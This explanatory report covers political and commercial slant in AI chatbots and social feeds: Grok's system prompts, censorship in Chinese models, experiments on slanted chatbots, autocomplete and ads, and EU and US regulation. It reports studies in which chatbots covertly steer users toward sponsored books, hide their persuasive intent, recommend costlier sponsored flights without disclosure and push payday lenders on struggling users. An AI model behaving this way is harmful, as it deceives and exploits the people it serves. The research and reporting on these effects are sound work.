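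xAI's published prompts did not give the full picture. In its explanation of the antisemitic posts, the company blamed a line telling Grok not to be afraid of offending people who are politically correct. Willison pointed out that this line appeared nowhere in the prompts xAI had published.

In the same month, users noticed that the new Grok 4 searched for Musk's posts before answering controversial questions. AINews' *Grok 4 Cited Elon Musk to Answer Political Questions* reports that outside developers suspected tuning or hidden instructions, and that xAI then changed the published prompt to stop the searches. The fix doesn't show which explanation was right, because an instruction can suppress behavior that came from training.

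### Telling an instruction from a habit

The cleanest way to separate the effect of a model from the effect of its instructions is to keep the model the same and change only the instructions. The *New York Times* did this with Grok, using the API to ask it 41 political questions under each of xAI's past system prompts. The questions came from NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago.

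*Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk's preferences* (FlowingData, 2025) quotes a *Times* passage reporting that, with the prompt of 11 July, more than half of Grok's answers had moved to the right, especially on government and the economy. About a third had moved to the left, mostly on social issues. A version for businesses that lacked these instructions gave more neutral answers, similar to those of ChatGPT and Gemini. The instructions therefore caused much of the slant in the public version, but they were a poor way to produce a consistent slant.

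X has a button called "Explain this post", which prompts Grok to write three sentences of context. Tsirtsis and colleagues found a slant in these explanations and traced it to a single line of the prompt. They ran the published prompt five times on each of 39 posts supporting abortion rights and 39 opposing them. Grok backed the author in 35% of its sentences about posts supporting abortion rights and in more than half of its sentences about posts opposing them. After adjusting for repeated answers to the same post, the researchers estimated the gap at 24 percentage points, with an uncertainty range of 9 to 38.

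The researchers then removed the prompt's four guidelines one at a time. Only the request for "truthful and based insights, challenging mainstream narratives" affected the gap. Without it, the gap shrank by about 20 points, and the rest could be due to chance. The request doesn't mention abortion, so its author may never have considered the subject. The posts date from 2016 and cover one topic, but the test is strong evidence that the request widened the gap, because nothing else changed.

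This method works only if outsiders know the instructions or can remove them. Slant that persists without a prompt could come from training or from a hidden instruction they cannot remove.

### What Chinese models leave out

Researchers have had to rely on indirect comparisons to study Chinese models. In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Pan and Xu (2026) asked four Chinese and five American models 145 questions about Chinese politics, 100 times each. When the questions were in Chinese, Baichuan's model refused 60% of them, DeepSeek 36%, Baidu's Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. No American model refused more than 3%.

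A user who gets a refusal at least knows that something is missing, but other answers gave no such sign. One Chinese model's answer described internet regulation as creating "a clean space" and omitted the Great Firewall, the system that blocks foreign websites. Another Chinese model's answer identified Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist. About 22% of DeepSeek's answers were completely inaccurate, compared with 6% to 10% for the American models.

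Decades of censorship have removed much of this information from the Chinese web, so gaps in the training data could explain some of the failures. If they explained all of them, the language of the question should matter more than the model's country of origin. Pan and Xu found that each model refused more often in Chinese than in English, but the gap was much smaller than that between Chinese and American models. The Chinese models also refused far less often on 30 less sensitive topics, which a general lack of ability would not explain.

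Both findings suggest that the companies, which Chinese law requires to limit political content, deliberately restrict their models' answers. ChatGLM refused least, which might be because it came out before the 2023 rules took effect or because of its academic origins. The study is observational, and *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators* cautions that a model's language is hard to separate from its country of origin. The tests used models from 2023 and early 2025, so today's refusal rates may differ.

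### Experiments with slanted chatbots

In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024) tested whether slanted chatbot answers change what users think. They randomly assigned 150 Republicans and 149 Democrats to a liberal, conservative or neutral chatbot, all built from GPT-3.5 with different hidden instructions. Participants did not learn of the slant until the end.

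In one task, participants gave their views on little-known subjects, such as covenant marriage, a form of marriage that is harder to end. They then questioned the chatbot and answered again. Most used it like a search engine, and 81% of first questions asked what the subject was. Compared with the neutral chatbot, the conservative chatbot multiplied Democrats' odds of a larger shift to the right by 2.7 on topics that conservatives usually support. On topics that liberals usually support, it multiplied those odds by about four for both parties.

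The liberal chatbot had no more effect than the neutral one on those liberal topics. The neutral chatbot had moved both parties to the left even though nobody had told it to lean, so the liberal one may have had little to add.

In the other task, participants acted as a mayor and divided a budget among four services. They discussed this first version with the chatbot and then submitted a final one. The table gives the average change, in percentage points of the budget, for people whose chatbot opposed their party.

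| Service | Democrats with the conservative chatbot | Republicans with the liberal chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Education | −5.7 | +5.0 |
| Welfare | −2.7 | +3.4 |
| Public safety | +3.0 | −6.6 |
| Veterans | +5.5 | −1.8 |

Democrats and Republicans each moved about 8% of the budget to the other side's priorities after a few messages. Four of the eight changes were statistically significant compared with the neutral chatbot: education in both groups, veterans among Democrats, and public safety among Republicans. The slanted chatbots used much the same persuasive techniques as the neutral one, but the conservative version emphasized safety and sacrifice, while the liberal version emphasized fairness and the vulnerable.

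Only 54% of the people with a slanted chatbot recognised that it was biased, and their views shifted about as much as everyone else's. The researchers didn't control who noticed the bias, and the groups were too small to rule out a modest benefit from noticing it.

The evidence that knowing about AI helped people resist the slant is weaker than the paper's conclusion suggests. People who said they knew more about AI than average moved differently in one of the opinion tests, and two budget results were borderline. The researchers also describe using AI knowledge as a control variable. The one clear result could therefore mean that Democrats who reported more knowledge moved further left whichever chatbot they used, rather than that they resisted the slant.

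These shifts are probably larger than an ordinary chatbot would cause. The instructions were openly partisan, the opinion topics were obscure, and participants answered again right after the conversation. Few people also have firm views on the exact percentages in a city budget.

A larger experiment from the winter of 2025–26 gives more hope that awareness protects people. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026), 2,144 Americans discussed an economic question with a chatbot that tried to persuade them of the view most economists hold. Some had first read that its training data favoured the other party, and this warning made the chatbot less persuasive. A general warning also helped in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026).

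The results are compatible with those of Fisher and colleagues. The warnings went to randomly chosen people before the conversation, whereas Fisher and colleagues asked about bias afterwards. But a warning can also make people resist good arguments. The chatbot in the economics experiment had instructions to be truthful, and the people who resisted it were more likely to keep a view that most economists reject.

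Most everyday chatbots are not instructed to persuade anyone, and they often shift their answers towards the user's views. In a small experiment with 83 people, described in *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (2026), 59% changed their opinion after talking to a chatbot that always disagreed with them, compared with 33% for one that reinforced their view and 31% for a balanced one. Only the difference between the opposing and balanced chatbots was statistically clear. These percentages would not include anyone who became more certain of the opinion they already held.

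In *DeliberationBench* (2026), people discussed policy with one of six models for an average of ten minutes. The gap between Democrats' and Republicans' opinions stayed about the same, whereas organised discussions among citizens on the same questions had narrowed it.

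## Whether people notice that they are being steered

In Fisher and colleagues' experiment, only about half of the people who talked to a slanted chatbot recognised that it was biased. People may also be unaware that software selects what they see, or know this but miss that the selection is slanted. Even those who notice the slant may not realise that it has changed their views.

Suppose Ben asks a chatbot which running shoes to buy, and it recommends three pairs. He may never think about the hundreds it left out. Even if he does, he may not know that one manufacturer paid to be included. And if a label tells him about the payment, he may buy that pair anyway, believing he would have chosen it without the chatbot. Researchers have to test separately whether people notice the filtering, the payment and the effect on their own choices, because someone who understands filtering may be no better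 than anyone else at spotting a paid recommendation.

### Knowing that a feed is filtered

Eslami, Rickman and colleagues (2015), in *I always assumed that I wasn’t really that close to [her]*, studied 40 Facebook users and found that 62.5% did not know the site screened out posts, according to Grainger College of Engineering's *Social media algorithms* (2015).

Forty people cannot represent all Facebook users, but their explanations for the missing posts show how filtering can go unnoticed. Some thought they had scrolled too fast or visited too rarely. Others thought their friends had stopped sharing with them. Jezebel's *Many, many Facebook users still don't know* describes one participant who had never seen a particular friend post anything and had assumed they weren't close. The ranking had led this person to a wrong conclusion about the friendship, even though nobody at Facebook had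 an opinion about it.

Participants were most upset to find that Facebook had hidden posts by close friends and family, but by the end of the study most were satisfied with their feeds. Two to six months later, Eslami and colleagues found that most were about as satisfied as they had been before learning about the filter. They also used Facebook more actively and felt more in control of it.

Pew Research Center's *Many Facebook users don’t understand how the site’s news feed works* reports that around half of US adults who used Facebook said they did not understand why it showed them some posts and not others. Someone can know that a feed is filtered without knowing how, so this result doesn't measure how many people noticed the filtering. The survey also predates chatbots and AI summaries, so it is a poor guide to what people know now.

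### Choosing a book with a chatbot's help

Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) ran the most detailed test of whether people notice a paid slant, reported in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*. In January and February 2026, they let 2,012 Americans who regularly read e-books choose one of 5,495 Kindle titles to receive after the experiment. Some participants used an ordinary search engine, and the rest talked to a chatbot running on one of five models, three American (Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5) and two Chinese (Qwen3 235b and DeepSeek v3.2).

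The software secretly marked a fifth of the books it showed as sponsored. It picked them at random, so they were no better or worse on average than the rest, and people choosing without any influence would have picked one about 20% of the time. Participants got one of five versions:

| Version | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search engine with sponsored books at the top of each page | 22.4% | 2.9% |
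| Chatbot that listed the sponsored book first but described every book neutrally | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade people to choose sponsored books | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with "Sponsored" labels and a warning | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| The same, without labels but with instructions to hide its intent | 40.7% | 9.5% |

The five models did not differ clearly from one another, so the effect does not depend on one company's chatbot.

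Salvi and colleagues measured detection by asking participants whether they had noticed any bias or promotion. Those who said yes named the books they thought the system had favoured, and their score was the share of those books that were actually sponsored. Those who said no scored zero. With the persuasive, unlabelled chatbot, 22.3% of people reported bias, and on average 80.1% of the books they named were sponsored. The average score for this chatbot was therefore 17.9%, which is low because most people reported no bias.

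Search users who suspected something did little better than guessing. Of the books they named, 24.4% were sponsored, compared with about 20% for random picks.

The score is harder to interpret for the version with labels, because someone who read the labels and thought the chatbot's advice was fair would say there was no bias and score zero. The share of people who saw the labels may therefore have been much higher than 35.1%.

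After choosing a book, participants could keep it or take $1 instead. Between 30% and 39% kept the book, with no clear difference between the versions. Salvi and colleagues take this as a sign that the chatbots had created genuine conviction. The result does suggest that people who got a sales pitch valued their books about as much as people who didn't. But the books cost $7.40 on average, and if most people would give one up for $1, the choice can't have mattered much to them.

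The researchers then revealed which books were sponsored and let everyone reconsider. In each of the three persuasion groups, roughly one in seven of those who had kept their book now gave it up, lowering the share who kept it by about 5 percentage points. The share fell just as much among people who had seen labels all along.

### Why wording mattered more than order

Listing sponsored books first had little effect on how often people chose them. In the search engine, the first two of the ten results on each page were sponsored, and people chose a sponsored book barely more often than the 20% expected by chance. The neutral chatbot listed the sponsored book first out of five, and 26.8% of people chose it. That is clearly above 20%, but the difference from the search engine could be due to chance. Persuasive wording raised the share by another 34 percentage points.

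This seems to conflict with the experiments on mock search pages, where the order of results alone changed many votes. The difference may come from the task. In those experiments, the order affected which arguments people read about politicians they mostly didn't know. Someone choosing a novel already has tastes, and can tell from a neutral description if they won't like the first book on the list.

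The persuasive chatbots promoted the sponsored books and played down the others, but rarely made outright false claims. They used superlatives and emotional language for sponsored books 96 percentage points more often than for other books, and linked sponsored books to the user's tastes 65 points more often. They attached caveats to the other books 55 points more often than to sponsored ones, and gave them flat descriptions 42 points more often.

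A chatbot might call a sponsored thriller "exactly right for someone who loves twists" and describe a better one as "a crime novel set in Oslo". A reader may discount the first description as a sales pitch, but nothing in the second looks suspicious.

Flat descriptions and caveats also seem to have mattered most. Users were about 21 percentage points more likely to choose a sponsored book when only the unsponsored books got caveats than when both kinds were treated equally. The difference was 19 points for flat descriptions and 12 points for linking a book to the user's tastes. These are correlations, because the models chose their own tactics. A hesitant user might have prompted more caveats and also been easier to persuade.

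The order of search results matters much more when an AI agent does the shopping. *CAVEAT* (2026) tested agents that buy things for a user. Adding sponsored slots near the top of the search results reduced how often a version of GPT-5.6 bought the best option from 100% to 63.3%. When the researchers moved a worse product into a sponsored slot, the agent went from never buying it to buying it 48 times out of 60. The slots were labeled, but a person who leaves the shopping to an agent might never see the label.

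### Writing with a slanted assistant

Autocomplete gives people less reason to suspect persuasion, because the suggested words become part of their own text. In *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues*, Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues (2026) ran two experiments in which 2,582 people wrote short essays on contested topics, some of them with suggestions from a slanted AI.

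Dolan (2026), in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*, describes two experiments. In the first, 1,485 people wrote about standardised tests in education. One group saw GPT-3.5 suggestions of about 24 words in favour of the tests, which they could accept by pressing the tab key. Another group wrote without help, and a third read a list of the AI's arguments before writing. In the second experiment, 1,097 people wrote about the death penalty, votes for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking, with suggestions from GPT-4. The researchers had asked for their opinions weeks earlier.

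Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* describes a participant who began answering a question about banning the death penalty with "In my view." The assistant suggested continuing that the death penalty should be illegal because it violates the Eighth Amendment.

People who wrote with the assistant ended up almost half a point closer to its position on a scale from 1 to 5. The suggestions had a larger effect than a list of the same arguments, so the information in them cannot fully explain the shift.

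About 30% of the people with autocomplete in the first experiment accepted none of its suggestions, and their attitudes shifted too. This suggests that reading suggestions while writing can be enough to shift people's attitudes, although those who chose not to accept any may already have differed from the others.

About three-quarters of the people who got slanted suggestions called them "reasonable and balanced", and most denied that the assistant had influenced their thinking. Most participants in an earlier study by the same group also missed the slant. Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, said after that study that writing with AI "doesn’t really feel like I’m being persuaded" (AIhub's *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* (2023)). People feel that they are putting their own thoughts into words with a little help.

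People also generally find it hard to notice that their own views have changed. To do so, a participant in the second experiment would have had to remember exactly what they thought several weeks before, which the researchers had on record.

Williams-Ceci suggests several possible mechanisms. People might adjust their opinions to fit what they have just written, or infer their opinions from it. The assistant's arguments might also be fresher in their minds. The experiments were not designed to distinguish between these mechanisms.

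### When labels and warnings help

Williams-Ceci and colleagues told some participants about the assistant's bias before they wrote and others straight afterwards. Neither warning reduced the shift. Williams-Ceci told Dolan that this surprised the team, because similar warnings had worked against misinformation.

In the book experiment, 55.5% of people chose a sponsored book when they saw labels and a warning, compared with 61.2% without them. This difference could be due to chance, but the margin of error runs from a drop of about 12 points to a rise of 1, so the labels may have helped somewhat. Even a 12-point drop would leave almost half of people choosing a sponsored book, compared with 20% if they chose at random. The two groups may also have differed slightly, because the labelled and unlabelled versions ran in separate rounds about two weeks apart.

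The chatbot promoted sponsored books in much the same way whether or not they were labeled as sponsored. It occasionally presented the sponsorship as a sign of quality.

A label saying that an AI wrote an argument also doesn't show whether the argument is one-sided. *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects* compared messages about policies on topics such as drug imports and salaries for college athletes. The messages were labelled as written by AI, labelled as written by a person, or not labelled.

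Other warnings have worked. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, participants classified tissue samples with advice from an AI that was wrong about some of them. Those who had read a warning repeated fewer of the AI's mistakes. A banner on a slanted search page cut the page's effect by almost half, and telling people that a chatbot's training data favoured the other party made the chatbot less persuasive.

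One possible reason for the difference is that some people had something else to rely on and others didn't. Someone classifying a tissue sample can look at the sample, a search user can open the lower results, and a party supporter can rely on their existing views. In the book experiment, a participant who distrusted the pitch for the sponsored book had only the same chatbot's lukewarm descriptions of the alternatives. The researchers had asked participants not to look the books up online. This explanation fits the results, but none of these experiments tested it. A direct test would give everyone the same warning and let only half of them consult another source.

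### Whether hidden influence is stronger

In the book experiment, hiding the chatbot's intent made its bias harder to notice but also made the chatbot less persuasive. The share of people who reported any bias fell from 22.3% to 14.6%, and sponsored choices fell from 61.2% to 40.7%. This result goes against a common worry about AI systems, that influence works best when nobody notices it.

To hide its intent, the chatbot had to give up some of what made it persuasive. The difference in length between its descriptions of sponsored and other books shrank from 67 words to 29. It described the two groups flatly almost equally often, and it linked sponsored books to the user's tastes much less often than before. Such changes in tactics and style statistically accounted for over 90% of the drop in how often people chose sponsored books.

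Hiding the intent probably didn't increase the share of people who were influenced without noticing. With the open sales pitch, 61.2% of people chose a sponsored book and 22.3% reported bias, so at least 38.9% chose one without reporting bias. With the hidden pitch, 40.7% chose a sponsored book, so at most 40.7% did so without reporting bias. If people who noticed the bias chose sponsored books as often as everyone else, the share who chose one without noticing was about 48% with the open pitch and 35% with the hidden one.

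These figures show how much influence a persuader loses by hiding the attempt, but the hidden and open pitches used different words. To test whether noticing itself weakens influence, researchers would have to keep the words the same and vary only what people know. The labelled version of the book experiment came close to this, and the label reduced influence only slightly or not at all. Studies that compare people who happened to notice with people who didn't are less informative. In the search experiments without a warning, people who noticed the slant moved further towards the favoured candidate than people who didn't.

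These experiments therefore offer little support for the claim that influence is stronger when people don't notice it, though they do support the claim that influence can be strong without being noticed.

### Advertisements inside answers

In *GenAI Advertising*, Tang, Sun and colleagues (2024) tested whether people recognise advertising in a chatbot's ordinary answers. They built a copy of ChatGPT's interface and told 179 people that the study was about the chatbot's personality. Participants used the chatbot for tasks such as planning meals or drafting a cover letter. Some got answers without ads. For the others, the chatbot promoted products in its answers an average of about eight times per conversation, and some of these people also saw a "Sponsored" link below each answer that contained an ad.

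Between 67% and 88% of people in the advertising groups noticed products or brands, but fewer realised that these were ads. "I couldn’t really tell whether it was advertising or not," one participant said, because the chatbot seemed to be making suggestions. About half of those shown the "Sponsored" link said they had not noticed it, and only three or four people clicked on it. More people than that asked the chatbot about the ads or told it to stop.

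People rated GPT-4o's answers with unlabelled ads as more credible and helpful than its answers without ads. When the ads were labelled, people trusted the chatbot less and found it more intrusive. Each group had only about 30 people and the study measured opinions of the chatbot rather than purchases, so it can't show how well the ads worked.

Tang and colleagues designed their chatbot to slip in ads, and Salvi and colleagues told theirs to persuade. In *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) instead tested 23 models as flight-booking assistants, with a system prompt that encouraged but did not require them to favour sponsoring airlines. Each model could recommend a sponsored flight or an otherwise similar one at little more than half the price.

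Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the expensive sponsored flight more than half the time. The rate was 83% for Grok 4.1 Fast, about 50% for GPT-5.1, 37% for Gemini 3 Pro and 28% for Claude 4.5 Opus. On average, the models recommended it to 64% of users who seemed well off and 49% of users who seemed poor. An instruction to put the customer first made many models recommend it less, but GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini often still recommended it more than 90% of the time.

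In another test, the user asked to book with a specific airline that was not a sponsor. Every model sometimes brought up a sponsored alternative. When they did, they left out its price 21% of the time and its sponsorship 65% of the time. Wu and colleagues found no false statements about the flights, so a user could have checked every fact and still missed the reason for the suggestion.

Disclosure and fair treatment did not go together. Claude 4.5 Opus almost never described the sponsored flight more favourably than the one the user wanted, but it also almost never disclosed the sponsorship. Grok 4.1 Fast favoured the sponsored flight in about 95% of its descriptions and disclosed the sponsorship about two-thirds of the time.

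*Just Ask for a Table* (Maier, Sopa and colleagues, 2026) repeated the tests on ten open models and two older OpenAI models. The open models recommended the sponsored flight 46.9% of the time, and the OpenAI models 53%. When the user first asked for a neutral comparison table, those rates fell to 1.0% and zero. Users don't have to notice anything suspicious for this to work, but they do have to think of asking for the table.

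A comparison table helps less when the product itself is the problem. When a user described money troubles and the sponsors were payday lenders, both OpenAI models promoted a lender in all 200 trials.

Measurement problems can easily distort the exact rates in this kind of research. In Maier and colleagues' first attempt, the model that graded the answers often ran out of space before giving a verdict, and the measured sponsored rate was 4.7%.

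### What OpenAI says about its ads

OpenAI began showing ads in ChatGPT on 9 February 2026, to US adults on its free and cheapest paid plans. It promises that "Ads do not influence the answers ChatGPT gives you" and that it labels every ad and keeps it visually separate from the answer (OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026)). The company chooses ads based on the topic of the conversation and the user's past chats and reactions to earlier ads. It excludes sensitive topics such as health and politics. By October, ads had reached 89 countries, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*.

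EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026) reports that the software is also separate, with a language model reading the conversation and proposing ads while a different system writes the answer. If the two are as separate as OpenAI describes, ChatGPT's ads should work less like the sales pitches in the book experiment and more like the placements, which had little effect.

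In March, OpenAI reported that ads had not affected its measures of users' trust. This can't confirm its promise that ads leave answers alone, because trust could also stay the same if ads changed the answers and nobody noticed. Tang and colleagues' participants, for example, gave higher ratings to answers with hidden ads. Comparing answers to the same questions on accounts with and without ads would be a better check.

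OpenAI is also testing Sponsored Agents, a format that lets a user who clicks on an ad chat with an AI agent sponsored by the advertiser. OpenAI's *Reimagining advertising with AI* announced the format in September. According to 최 (2026), in *챗GPT 광고, 배너 넘어 '대화형'으로⋯오픈AI, 후원 에이전트 시험*, OpenAI labels these chats as advertising and keeps them separate from ChatGPT's own answers and the user's earlier conversation.

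This is closer to the labelled chatbot in the book experiment, which still got more than half of participants to choose a sponsored product. The comparison is imperfect because someone who clicks on a shoe company's ad expects to hear about its shoes, while the participants thought of their chatbot as a general adviser on books.

Google puts ads in the AI summaries on its search pages. Maier and colleagues note that it extended these ads to desktop computers in May 2025 and to eleven more countries by December.

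### Repeated use and lasting effects

Almost all of these results come from a single session. Salvi and colleagues did not check whether people read the books they chose, and Williams-Ceci and colleagues measured attitudes right after the writing task. Naaman told Science News that to flip an election, "you only need 20,000 people in Pennsylvania". For autocomplete to do that, the shift in attitudes would have to last until election day and change votes as well as survey answers.

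*How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* found that people who repeatedly interact with a biased AI become more biased in several kinds of judgement. The tissue experiment also had a second phase without the AI, to test whether people would keep making its mistakes on their own. Both studies involved simpler judgements than forming a political opinion or choosing what to buy, so they suggest that a slant can build up but don't show by how much.

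Repeated use could also weaken the influence, since someone who buys three disappointing books on a chatbot's advice may start to doubt its next suggestion. But someone who enjoys the books may stop checking the advice altogether.

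## Disclosure, outside scrutiny and user control

Users can rarely check whether a feed or a chatbot is steering them, because companies keep the ranking weights, payments and instructions private. Some laws require operators to explain their systems and let outsiders examine them. Other laws forbid manipulation or require neutrality. Researchers have also built tools that let people set the filter themselves. Some of these remedies target what operators deliberately choose to show, while others can also address a slant that nobody chose.

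### What the Digital Services Act requires

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) puts its strictest duties on platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The European Commission, the EU's executive body, enforces those duties and can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover.

| Article | Duty | Use against learned slant | Use against operator selection |
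|---|---|---|---|
| 27 | Explain the main ranking parameters in the terms and conditions | Tells users what the ranking rewards, but not what kind of feed results | Covers standing rules, if the company admits to them |
| 34 and 35 | Assess risks every year and reduce them | Good, if the company measures what users see | Weak, because the company reports on itself |
| 38 | Offer at least one option not based on profiling | Removes personal tailoring but not popularity effects | None, because the operator designs this option too |
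| 40 | Give researchers data | Good | Good only if the data include internal settings |

Article 27 requires platforms to disclose the criteria that matter most and the reasons for their relative importance. X could probably comply by stating that it favours posts the viewer is likely to reply to or share, without publishing any weights. A thousandfold boost for the owner's posts, like the one Platformer reported in 2023, would surely count as a main parameter, but if X left it out, nobody could tell from reading the terms. Explanations of individual recommendations can also be inaccurate. *Alexandria* (Kolluri, Su and colleagues, 2025) cites research in which TikTok's stated reasons for recommending videos did not always match what the user had done.

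Article 34 of the EU's Digital Services Act covers risks including those to elections, media pluralism, public health and the wellbeing of minors. Companies must consider how the design of their ranking contributes to each risk, and an independent auditor then checks whether they have complied. This is a sensible way to look for a slant that a ranking system has learned, since the company must search for effects nobody intended, but a poor way to catch an owner who deliberately favours himself.

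Profiling, in Article 38, means using personal data to predict things such as someone's interests. Both a chronological feed and a list of popular posts avoid it. TikTok's unpersonalised feed shows popular videos from the user's area and around the world, so popularity bias remains. Even a chronological feed keeps some of the algorithm's influence, because people still see posts from accounts the algorithm led them to follow.

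*What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) describes the two kinds of access that Article 40 gives researchers. Researchers, including those at nonprofits, can collect publicly visible data from a service without special approval. Researchers vetted by a regulator can also request non-public data if they need it to study the risks in Article 34 or the company's efforts to reduce them. AlgorithmWatch, a nonprofit, is using vetted access to find out whether Google's AI summaries harm media pluralism by taking clicks away from news sites.

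Data access is the duty most likely to help researchers tell the two slants apart. X's internal scores for Musk's posts in July 2024 would probably settle whether the company boosted them that month. But researchers have to know which records to ask for, and a company can ask the regulator to change a request that would expose trade secrets.

### What enforcement has produced

In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million, the first fine under the DSA. It objected that X sold the blue badge, which Twitter had once reserved for accounts it had verified, in a way that could deceive users about who was behind an account. It also objected that X's public archive of advertisements was inadequate and that X obstructed researchers who wanted public data, but none of its objections concerned which posts the feed favours.

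The EU announced on 15 July 2026 that it had accepted X's remedies, according to Satellifacts (*DSA : Bruxelles accepte les mesures correctives du réseau social X*, 2026). The plan covers transparency and researchers' access to data (EUbusiness, *Brussels accepts X plan to comply with EU's Digital Services Act*, 2026), and X has six months to carry it out (Executive Digest, *Plataforma X tem seis meses para cumprir exigências da UE de transparência*, 2026). Researchers may therefore have to wait until January 2027 for that access, about three years after the Commission opened the case.

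The Commission has since begun to scrutinise feeds themselves, mostly for their effects on wellbeing rather than for political slant. In February 2026 it preliminarily found that TikTok's design is addictive, citing features such as endless scrolling. ByteDance reportedly hoped for revenue of up to $186 billion in 2025, so a 6% fine could come to about $11 billion (Stokel-Walker's *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk* (2026)). TikTok called the finding "categorically false". In July the Commission objected to Instagram and Facebook on similar grounds, including their personalised recommendations (MediaPost's *EU Commission* (2026)).

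The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach*, published on 6 November, describes the case closest to the feedback loops discussed earlier. In this "rabbit hole effect", someone who interacts with videos about sadness, isolation or body image gets more and more of them. The Commission says TikTok neither assessed this risk properly nor did enough to reduce it. TikTok called the findings "fundamentally inaccurate", according to Euronews' *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' feed over 'rabbit hole effect'* (2026). The findings are preliminary, so TikTok can still contest them before any decision.

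TikTok's risk report shows how a company can meet a duty to assess risks without revealing much. Isola (2026) found in *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* that TikTok gives a single set of ratings to a broad category, "Online Engagement Risks", which also includes dangerous challenges and excessive use. TikTok rates this category as medium-high risk before its safeguards and medium after them.

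The main safeguard is software that breaks up runs of similar videos, but the report does not state how much repetition it allows. To support the lower rating, TikTok cites the number of videos it removed for breaking its rules on self-harm and dangerous challenges. But the software deals with videos that break no rule, so the number of removals can't show whether it works. Isola similarly objects that the report counts how many people use TikTok's user controls, but not what happens to their feeds. A better test would take accounts that had watched one sad video and count the sad videos among their next hundred, with the software on and off.

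The Commission is also investigating X over Grok, which let users turn photographs of real people into sexualised images in late 2025 and early 2026. At least 23,000 of the images were of child sexual abuse. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, asks what the DSA can achieve against more contested harms if regulators cannot enforce it in a case like this. Political slant is one of those more contested harms. An older investigation of X's ranking bears more directly on slant, and in January 2026 the Commission extended it to cover X's move to a ranking model based on Grok.

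Chatbots have only just come under the Digital Services Act's strictest rules. On 31 August 2026 the European Commission classed ChatGPT as a very large online search engine (*Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*), and OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply. ChatGPT's search function has 159.1 million users in the EU, more than three times the threshold, but many ChatGPT answers involve no search. Vermeulen and Lemoine think the rest of the chatbot might count as a "related system" that OpenAI must include in its risk assessment, though the Commission has not settled this.

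They also expect the assessment to cover how ChatGPT chooses and cites its sources, because media pluralism is one of the named risks. If they are right, OpenAI would have to examine the influence of state media on answers in Russian or Chinese, a learned slant that no user could detect from a single answer. It will also have to publish a searchable record of its ads. It is less certain that Article 27 applies, since it is written for platforms rather than search engines.

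So far the DSA has led to a fine, a plan and several disputed findings. These suggest that regulators are paying attention, but they aren't evidence that any feed has become less slanted.

### Bans on manipulation and bias

The EU's AI Act, a separate law, has banned some manipulative uses of AI since February 2025. The ban applies only if all of these conditions hold:

- The system uses techniques that work below the level of awareness, or that are purposefully manipulative or deceptive.
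- They appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision.
- People take a decision they would not otherwise have taken.
- The decision causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

The chatbot that hid its sales pitch in the book experiment arguably meets the first three conditions, but getting the wrong novel is not a significant harm. The chatbots that promoted payday lenders to people with money troubles come closer to meeting all the conditions, and the Act has a related ban on exploiting someone's economic situation. A search page that sways an election is harder to classify, because the Act does not make clear whether voting for a different candidate is a harm.

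The Act's ban will rarely apply to learned slants, and it reaches little beyond the worst cases of operator selection. An operator can breach it without intending harm, because it covers techniques with the "effect" of distorting behaviour as well as those with that objective. But a news app that drifts towards crime stories because readers click on them is hardly using a deceptive technique. Under the Act's preamble, ordinary, lawful advertising practices are also not in themselves manipulation.

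A ban on a specific type of product is easier to apply than one that depends on "an appreciably impaired ability to decide", which is harder to test for. For example, the EU's ban on AI tools that undress people in photographs took effect in the first week of December 2026, and a regulator can test such a tool by uploading a picture.

The United States has addressed chatbot bias through rules for government purchasing. President Trump's July 2025 executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, directs agencies to buy only language models that are truth-seeking and ideologically neutral. Developers must not intentionally build partisan judgments into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. A company can meet the neutrality requirement partly by disclosing documents such as its system prompt or test results.

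The word "intentionally" means this requirement targets deliberate selection by operators. It does not clearly cover an unintended left lean from raters' preferences, although a false answer might still break the truth-seeking rule. The order also does not protect the public, because a company can sell the government one version and give everyone else another. When the *New York Times* tested Grok in 2025, the version for businesses already lacked the political instructions in the public one.

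Testing for compliance would also be difficult, because a model that adapts its answers to whoever seems to be asking might give neutral answers to a government examiner and slanted ones to everyone else.

US advertising law deals with the narrower question of whether somebody paid. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) considers an advertisement deceptive if its format misleads people about whether it is an advertisement, even if every claim about the product is true. FTC staff told search companies in 2002 and again in 2013 to clearly distinguish paid results from other results. By the same reasoning, an operator could be breaking the law if its flight-booking assistant recommends a sponsor without disclosing the sponsorship.

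These rules have a clear test, since a payment leaves a record. But they don't apply to an owner who promotes his own politics without being paid, or to a slant that an AI system learned in training. They also rely on labels, which did little to protect people in the book experiment.

### Who decides what is neutral

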